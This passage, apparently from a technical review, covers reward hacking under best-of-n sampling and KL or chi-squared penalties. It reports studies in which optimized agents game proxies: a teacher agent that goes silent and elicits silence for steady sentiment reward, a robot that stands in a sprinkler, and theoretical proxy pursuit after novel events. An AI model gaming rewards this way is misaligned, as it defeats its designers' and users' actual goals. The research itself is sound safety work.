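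Best-of-n also depends on coverage, or how often the reference model produces good answers. If 1% of its answers are good, four draws include a good one only 4% of the time, and 100 draws do so 63% of the time. A safe n may therefore be too small to help. Huang and colleagues also propose a different selection rule that doesn't get worse as n grows.

### When the rise and fall must occur

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* ranks answers by proxy score and examines how true reward changes along the ranking. According to its main theorem, as n grows, average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The paper predicts a rise and then a fall when true reward increases with proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers and decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones.

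The theorem does not hold for every bounded true reward, although it is meant to. Suppose the three-answer example had a fourth answer with the highest proxy score, an acceptability of 1, and a probability of 0.00001, taken from answer 3's probability. Acceptability would still rise to 0.84 at n = 4 and fall to about 0.40 at n = 500, but then climb to nearly 1 by n = 1,000,000. The theorem does hold if true reward rises and then falls only once along the ranking, as in the original example.

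The condition on the lowest-scoring answers also doesn't determine whether a second draw helps. Going from one draw to two changes average true reward by exactly twice the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile. If the two are positively correlated under the default, the second draw raises average true reward. If true reward also declines toward the very top of the proxy ranking, the average must eventually fall as n grows.

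To choose n, the paper proposes an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the algorithm finds the n for which

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

At that point, a slightly larger n neither helps nor hurts. In the three-answer example, the solution is about 4.4, which rounds to the correct answer, 4.

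HedgeTune can also tune a softer method, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, the pick is random, so the method reproduces the default. The researchers tested both methods with small reward models, some trained on data with 25% label noise. Choosing n or λ well prevented the fall in true reward. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the unoptimized default, λ = 0, worked best.

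### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

Another approach keeps n large and corrects the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on the reference model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those in its training data, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score and picks the answer with the highest corrected score.

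In the three-answer example, a penalty of just over 0.02 on answer 3 would leave answer 1 with the highest score, and acceptability would approach 0.9 as n grew. The penalty wouldn't help with a proxy that overrates the most common output, as Wahi's proxy B does.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters and sampled up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any n and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

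| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The combination did best on GSM8K and lost only 1.5 points after its peak. One long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates by reward score, but the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

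On the two harder tests, the penalty did better without the reward model. Picking the most typical-looking answer, with no estimate of its quality, beat picking by quality score. This is good evidence that the reward model had become misleading on those questions, but a preference for typical answers would also mark down a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method. The strength of the penalty matters too. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8, and the researchers needed the correct answers to measure this difference.

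### Why the proxy can't show when to stop

If answer 3 in the three-answer example had an acceptability of 1 instead of 0.4, every default probability and proxy score would stay the same, so any test based only on these would give the same result. But acceptability would rise with every extra draw, and the best n would change from 4 to the largest number the designer could run.

A common way to test a reward model is to check how it ranks ordinary pairs of answers. That test would not reveal the problem either, just as it would not with Wahi's proxy A. In the original example, the proxy ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. To choose n, a designer needs to know the true value of the answers that best-of-n would select.

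One way to find out is to run best-of-n at several values of n and have people judge only the winners. With 400 judgements each for n = 1 and n = 4, the improvement from 0.743 to 0.844 would be about 3.6 standard errors, enough to detect reliably. The number of judgements needed doesn't grow with n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests that a stronger reward model or a language-model judge could supply the true rewards. This is cheaper, but the judge is a second proxy. If it also overrates long answers, it may give high scores to the answers that people would reject. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their gold scores, since even human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

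The right n can also depend on the kind of question. The reward model that was still fairly accurate on GSM8K at n = 512 was almost always wrong on BigBench-Hard, so judgements on one kind of question may not justify using the same n for another.

A designer without reliable judgements can still use the limit that best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times likelier. If the default gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and the designer can accept once in 1,000, any n up to 10 keeps the rate acceptable, however bad the proxy is. The limit doesn't show whether best-of-10 gives better answers than the default.

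## KL regularization toward a reference policy

Best-of-n sampling selects among a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can instead train the model to score well on the proxy, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. This penalty is usually part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reference policy is usually the language model as it was before RLHF.

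### The penalty and the best policy under it

The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the new policy π and the reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy for a feed fills the top slot with a friend's post 90% of the time and an advert 10% of the time, and a new policy shows each of them half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

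The measure depends on the order of the two policies, so swapping them in this example gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. Dropping one of the reference's outputs also increases the divergence much less than adding a new one. A policy that never shows the advert is only 0.11 nats from the reference, but if the reference never showed the advert, a policy that showed it even occasionally would be infinitely far away.

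Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

(average proxy score under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer, while developers spread the penalty over its tokens (words or parts of words).

The best policy has a simple formula. Let r(x) be the proxy score of output x, and define

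π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence from the score, and π\* is the posterior. In the three-answer example, the default gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, and answer 1 scores 0.14 higher. With β = 0.1, the evidence makes answer 1 exp(0.14/0.1), or about four, times as likely as answer 2.

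| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization (the default) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.55 |

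Acceptability peaks near β = 0.035 and falls below the default's when β is less than about 0.008, just under a quarter of the best value.

A single β treats the score as equally reliable evidence about every answer. Here the score is good evidence about answers 1 and 2 but misleading about answer 3. Gans proves that if the score exactly equaled acceptability, the best policy would do at least as well as the default at every β. He recommends a larger β when the score may be wrong or goals may change. A small β concentrates the model on answers that suit one score, which leaves fewer good answers for users who want something else.

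Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the scoring were perfect, because people want a language model to produce varied text and to have probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and dialogue systems trained only for reward. They acknowledge that the Bayesian interpretation gives little guidance on choosing β.

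The formula describes the best policy, which training may never reach. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the model's starting point did not change. The penalty made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

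### When errors have heavy tails

Because the scores in the three-answer example lie between 0.48 and 0.64, the penalty limits how much more likely any answer can become. An answer's probability can increase by a factor of at most exp((highest score − average score)/β), which is 2.4 when β = 0.1. This cap does not exist when scores have no upper limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The paper's first theorem shows that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

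The policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of an error above x under the reference policy is 1/x³ for every x of at least 1. Errors above a threshold then average 1.5 times the threshold. The table shows three policies that make errors above a threshold more common and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

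| Errors above | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The gain grows tenfold with each row while the divergence shrinks toward zero. This is impossible with light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), an error twice as large would add about twice as much to the divergence, so a larger gain would require a larger divergence.

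None of the gain in the table is true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence is close to zero must have nearly the same average true value as the reference. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since the outcome is about as good as the default. But this depends on true value being light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if losses are too, the first theorem also applies to them. A trading system could then have an enormous expected loss even with a tiny divergence from its reference policy.

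With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the best policy fails and any policy can be improved on. The policy that training finds then depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will rise together, which may also bring real gains. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to keep the divergence near a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Exploiting larger errors uses up some of the allowed divergence, so the system has to exploit errors less often or give up some quality. Giving up quality matters less to the score when most of the score already comes from errors.

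Light-tailed errors give a much better result if they are also independent of true value. Because exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), the optimization then raises true value and error separately. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 for true value and 2 for error. At β = 1, average true value rises to 1 and average error to 4. At β = 0.5, they rise to 2 and 8. Most of the apparent improvement is error, but weakening the penalty still raises true value. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with light-tailed, independent errors, average true value rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided true value has no upper limit under the reference policy.

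They find the same split for a system that picks at random among outputs whose scores exceed a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, average true value returns to the reference policy's level if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, and grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed enough. Both results again assume that error and true value are independent. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem for selection in general, and replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer would not solve it.

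### Testing the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama passages looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed, but a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that generates random tokens.

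Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem does the opposite, raising the average score a lot with little divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, and two reward models are a small sample. Scores from a model with a limited input length are also bounded, so what matters in practice is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach.

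If errors in reward models are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should keep rising as developers weaken the penalty. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors aren't independent of true value, since answers that exploit a reward model may have features people dislike. Errors also depend on true value in the three-answer example, where the proxy overrates the worst answer most. Acceptability falls to 0.4 even though the scores are bounded and so can't have heavy tails.

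A weaker condition than independence would be more realistic, but the obvious candidate fails. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with a true value below −1 or above 1. For those in between, it has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true value, and its errors are light-tailed. But a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling output with a lucky error as from an output that is really worth more than 6. However high the threshold rises, average true value never climbs past 1. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the better middling outputs need less luck.)

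Developers can prevent heavy tails by capping the scores. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, for example, researchers commonly limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But a cap can introduce its own error when extreme outcomes matter. Capped rewards penalize a stock-trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one.

### When the reference policy is an imitator

The results so far assume that the reference policy can be trusted. But a language model's reference policy is typically itself a model trained to imitate what people write. Cohen and colleagues argue that a system can stay close to an imitator and still stray from the people it imitates.

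In the earlier example, the imitator gave a probability of 0.001 to wiring all of a company's money to a stranger, which the person would never do. The imitator is still an excellent copy, because the divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. For an agent that always wires the money, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is 6.9 nats, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite. Training an imitator keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small. This mainly ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what people do, and has much less effect on the small probabilities it gives to things people never do.

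Collecting more data doesn't solve this in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove it for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about the person, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts near-perfect pursuit of the proxy.
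2. The twin needs a longer program, but only by a fixed number of bits, Δ. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original hypothesis.
3. Until E happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so no amount of data reduces the twin's relative weight.
4. When E happens, an agent can start pursuing the proxy at a cost of at most about Δ bits of KL divergence. It pays this once, for the rest of its existence.

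Δ is the length of the programs needed to describe the proxy, recognize E and set the target score, plus a constant. It is small when the proxy and the event are simple. If Δ were 30 bits, the total KL divergence would be at most 21 nats. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest remaining one becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

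The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the KL limit. For this to be dangerous, the agent must also be capable enough to find the policy, and near-perfect pursuit of the proxy must be harmful. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, so an experiment is needed to show whether a KL limit to a real language model allows similar policies.

### Paying for silence

Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a small sentiment model rated from 0 to 1. The reference policy for the teacher was also Mixtral.

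An ordinary per-token KL penalty was hard to tune. Either it stopped affecting the agent's behavior once the agent found a good strategy, or it was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The experiments therefore used a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5, so the agent could get a steady reward by leading the student to stay silent too. Its first few empty replies used up much of the KL limit. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved toward the same behavior but with only moderate success.

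A KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests.

The unoptimized default also produced better conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose Mixtral's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent's over the 20-nat agent's 82% of the time. The default did better partly because the reward, the cheerfulness of the student's replies, was a poor proxy for good teaching. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being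 simple to describe, but silence is simple for other reasons.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but the agent was silent at least as often. A developer monitoring only divergence per token would have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to the default. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking total divergence instead.

### A cautious imitator that asks for help

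The proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference policy, which imitates a person. The new policy considers all the hypotheses about the person that are still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the policy asks a person what to do.

Suppose two hypotheses about an accountant remain plausible:

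| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.398 | 0.30 |
| Wire all the money to a stranger | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give the transfer a small positive probability, which an optimizer could increase. The cautious imitator gives it zero probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward.

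If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, so any upper limit on the first also holds for the second. Designers can make the true description as likely as they want to remain among the hypotheses by keeping less plausible ones too, but the imitator will then ask for help more often. These requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

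Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model, because the exact version requires too much computation. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might overlook the same possibility. The method also needs someone available to answer, and it limits how far a system can surpass the people it imitates.

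A learned reference policy can also have too little variance. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations of robot control. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predicted variance shrank almost to zero, even though their predictions there were poor. The KL penalty then became enormous, and training became slow and unstable. One term of the penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' mean actions, divided by twice the reference's variance. For a difference of 0.1, this term is 0.5 if the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 if it is 0.01.

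Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, which weakens the penalty there and lets the robot learn for itself. This is sensible when the reward is reliable and the demonstrations are only meant to speed up learning. If the reference is supposed to prevent harm, the weaker penalty can allow harmful actions in unfamiliar situations, which is what worries Cohen and colleagues. Their cautious imitator is also uncertain in those situations, but it asks for help instead of allowing more actions.

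### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Developers who optimize a learned reward model generally keep the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason, which is that a model trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers have moved away from the penalty most in training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and there may be no learned reward model to exploit.

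Some recipes for such tasks drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes this as common practice and states that it allows freer updates without causing over-optimization or instability. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with a coefficient β of only 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the model almost back to its reference, and the model's score on a mathematics competition then improved little.

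Other work keeps only a weak penalty. *Euston* (2026) trains a model to judge mathematical statements true or false, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a reward that depends only on whether the final label is correct. Such a low coefficient lets the model move far from the reference policy, so the paper treats a separate test of general abilities as essential. The reward is accurate, but checking the label doesn't detect whether the model has become worse at everything else, which is the problem of omitted attributes again.

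An accurate reward doesn't prevent over-optimization either. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model without a KL penalty until its score on new problems peaked, then continued from that point with no penalty or with penalties of different strengths. With no penalty, the score on new problems fell while the training reward kept rising. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. The researchers blame the asymmetry of KL divergence, which lets a model abandon most of its ways of solving problems with only a small penalty, just as the feed in the earlier example could drop the advert for 0.11 nats. They got steadier gains by including a correct answer from the reference model in every group of training answers.

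This conflicts with the results in the *Olmo 3* report, perhaps because the models, the data or the length of training differed. The effect of a given coefficient also varies between experiments. A coefficient of 0.001 made the penalty too strong for the Skywork model, while even 0.1 was too weak in the *ARMOR* experiment. Developers have to estimate the divergence because they can't sum over every possible answer, and differences in how they do this may partly explain the variation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several methods, all at a coefficient of 0.1. A common one, which adds a particular estimate directly to the training loss, systematically pushes the model in the wrong direction and did worse than methods without this bias. Some failures that developers attribute to the penalty may therefore be due to the way they computed it.

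A weaker penalty clearly hurts performance in some tasks. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that has to navigate to a target viewpoint succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with a coefficient of 0.05, and 9.4% with 0.01. Leaving the reference policy alone would have been best. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the training signal comes from the model itself and no program checks the answers, so the researchers consider the penalty critical. Its size made little difference on math problems like those in training but a large difference on programming tasks.

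*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps the KL penalty partly because, as Korbak and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds, the optimal policy collapses without it. It also cites evidence that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective penalty for image generators in *GARDO*. When they rewarded a model for legible text in its pictures, it produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Penalizing every image slowed learning, so they penalized only the roughly 10% of images that the proxy rated much higher than two other reward models did. In the three-answer example, this would be like penalizing only answer 3 and leaving the system free to prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The method works only if the other reward models don't share the proxy's error.

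### References that move

Several training methods now measure the penalty from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in experiments that start from an untrained model and so have no trusted reference. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and regularly resets the reference to the current model, so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference, because otherwise the penalty came to dominate training and progress slowed. It still favors using a penalty, and suggests that the case for removing it applies mainly to models that haven't yet had supervised training.

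A moving reference steadies training but gradually removes the protection of staying near a trusted default. If every round reaches its best policy, each one multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), so ten rounds with β = 0.1 give the same result as one round with β = 0.01. In the three-answer example, acceptability rises from 0.743 to 0.82 after one round and 0.86 after three, then falls to 0.78 after ten and 0.55 after twenty. From the thirteenth round on, it is below the original default's 0.743, although β never changes.

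## Stricter penalties for leaving the reference policy

A KL penalty only lightly penalizes making a very rare output common, because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. Two stricter measures penalize this much more heavily. Let w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x) be the factor by which the new policy π changes the probability that the reference policy π₀ gives to output x.

- The KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy.
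- The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of w² under the reference policy, minus 1.
- The maximum ratio is the largest value of w. A quantilizer keeps it at or below 1/q.

The difference is enormous for the three policies that exploited heavy-tailed errors in the previous section:

| Errors above | Gain in average proxy score | KL | χ² | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
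| 1 million | 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| 1 billion | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |

As the exploit grows, the KL divergence shrinks while the other two measures explode.

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses the use of this whole family in training language models. KL is still the most popular choice as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and many alternatives have disappeared within one generation of models.

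### How far an average can move

A chi-squared limit restricts how much any average can change. Let f be a quantity such as the proxy's error, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference policy. Writing E₀ for an average under the reference policy and E_π for one under the new policy,

E_π[f] − μ = E₀[(w − 1)(f − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (f − μ)² is σ², and the average of (w − 1)² is exactly χ². Therefore

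E_π[f] − μ ≤ σ√χ².

The heavy-tailed error in the table has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so with χ² limited to 0.15, no policy can raise the average error by more than 0.34. A KL limit of 0.15 allowed a rise of 15, and Kwa and colleagues proved that such a limit allows arbitrarily large increases.

The bound requires the error to have a finite variance. If the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite and a chi-squared limit fails as well. A cap on the maximum ratio still works, because the average size of the errors is finite and the cap lets it grow by at most a factor of 1/q. Both limits only restrict how much error the optimizer can add.

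In the three-answer example the scores are bounded, so the choice of measure matters less. Subtracting λ × χ² from the average score gives a best acceptability of 0.878, compared with 0.86 for the KL penalty and 0.88 for a quantilizer. The chi-squared penalty has a much larger margin for error than the KL penalty. It does worse than the default only when λ falls below about a fiftieth of its best value (0.0007 instead of 0.036), whereas the KL penalty did worse once β was less than about a quarter of its best value.

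### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who wrote *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to decide how strong the penalty should be. They rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation there is r, the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward has a variance of 1 − r². Applying the bound to this difference and rearranging gives

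(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where σ_R and σ_R̃ are the original standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy. A designer can therefore maximize the average proxy score minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). The penalty disappears if the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is not larger for a worse proxy, despite the factor 1/r. At χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain can be at most 0.63 standard deviations when r is 0.9, and 0.05 when r is 0.1.

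In the three-answer example, the correlation r is 0.88, and the formula gives a policy that chooses answer 1 about 95% of the time and answer 3 about 5%. The theorem guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.834, and the policy achieves 0.875. If answer 3 were a hundred times rarer, r would rise to 0.999 and λ would fall to about a tenth of its value. But the policy would choose answer 3 only about 0.15% of the time, because the penalty for making an answer more likely is larger when the answer is rarer.

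The formula's weakness is that the designer must know r, and estimating r requires the true values of a sample of outputs. In the version with the rarer answer 3, a sample of 100 answers would miss it 98% of the time. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, the formula would remove the penalty, and the system would give answer 3 every time.

### Comparing actions or comparing situations

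A penalty can compare either what two policies do in each situation or how often they end up in each situation. Small differences in action can add up to large differences in outcome. In a simulated insulin pump, one policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Each dose looked almost normal, but patients' blood glucose went far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that comparing actions can't guarantee an improvement, whichever f-divergence the designer uses and however it is scaled. In their proof, an agent is sometimes in a good situation from which it can slip irreversibly into a bad one. The new policy doubles the chance of slipping at each step, which the proxy rewards. If the chance rises from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence of that choice is about 0.004 nats. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% over a period ten times as long, the divergence is about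 0.0004 nats. In both cases, the share of the period that the agent spends in the bad situation rises from a half to about two thirds. Lower chances of slipping over a longer period can therefore make the penalty as small as desired without reducing the harm.

Their remedy compares occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. Nobody can calculate these shares directly in a complex environment, so the method estimates them during training:

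1. It runs the current policy and the reference policy.
2. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy produced each situation and action. The network's output estimates log w.
3. It subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward that grows exponentially with this output.
4. It updates the policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are the same, since the model doesn't influence which prompt it gets. They differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect the inputs it gets later.

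### Results against KL

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, the reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving. In the pandemic task, it imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, and the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. In the glucose task, it imitated an established insulin controller, and the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In the chatbot task, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. In the last task, a robot watered tomatoes but could get a high proxy score by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

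The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
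| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as above | 6.86 |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the optimizer did much worse than the reference policy on every task. Comparing situations usually mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. On the glucose task, for example, neither penalty on actions improved on the reference policy, while both penalties on situations improved on it by about a third. Chi-squared made a large difference only on the tomato task. When the penalties compared only actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on three of the five tasks. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty that compared situations and ignored actions.

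Staying close to the reference policy also limited improvement. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 on traffic, −43.4 on glucose and −2.65 on the pandemic task. The chi-squared penalty in the last row achieved about 85% of the possible improvement on traffic and glucose, but only about 11% on the pandemic task.

The chi-squared penalty worked at more strengths than KL did, as in the three-answer example. On the chatbot task, it beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, which spanned a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained chatbots with the reference model. At the best strength, the five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs varied more, from 12% to 54%, because one ended in reward hacking.

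For these comparisons, the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. The chi-squared method also failed badly when its penalty was too weak. On traffic, halving its best coefficient made the results vary wildly between runs, and using a quarter of it gave a median of −54.35.

### The worst proxy error consistent with the correlation

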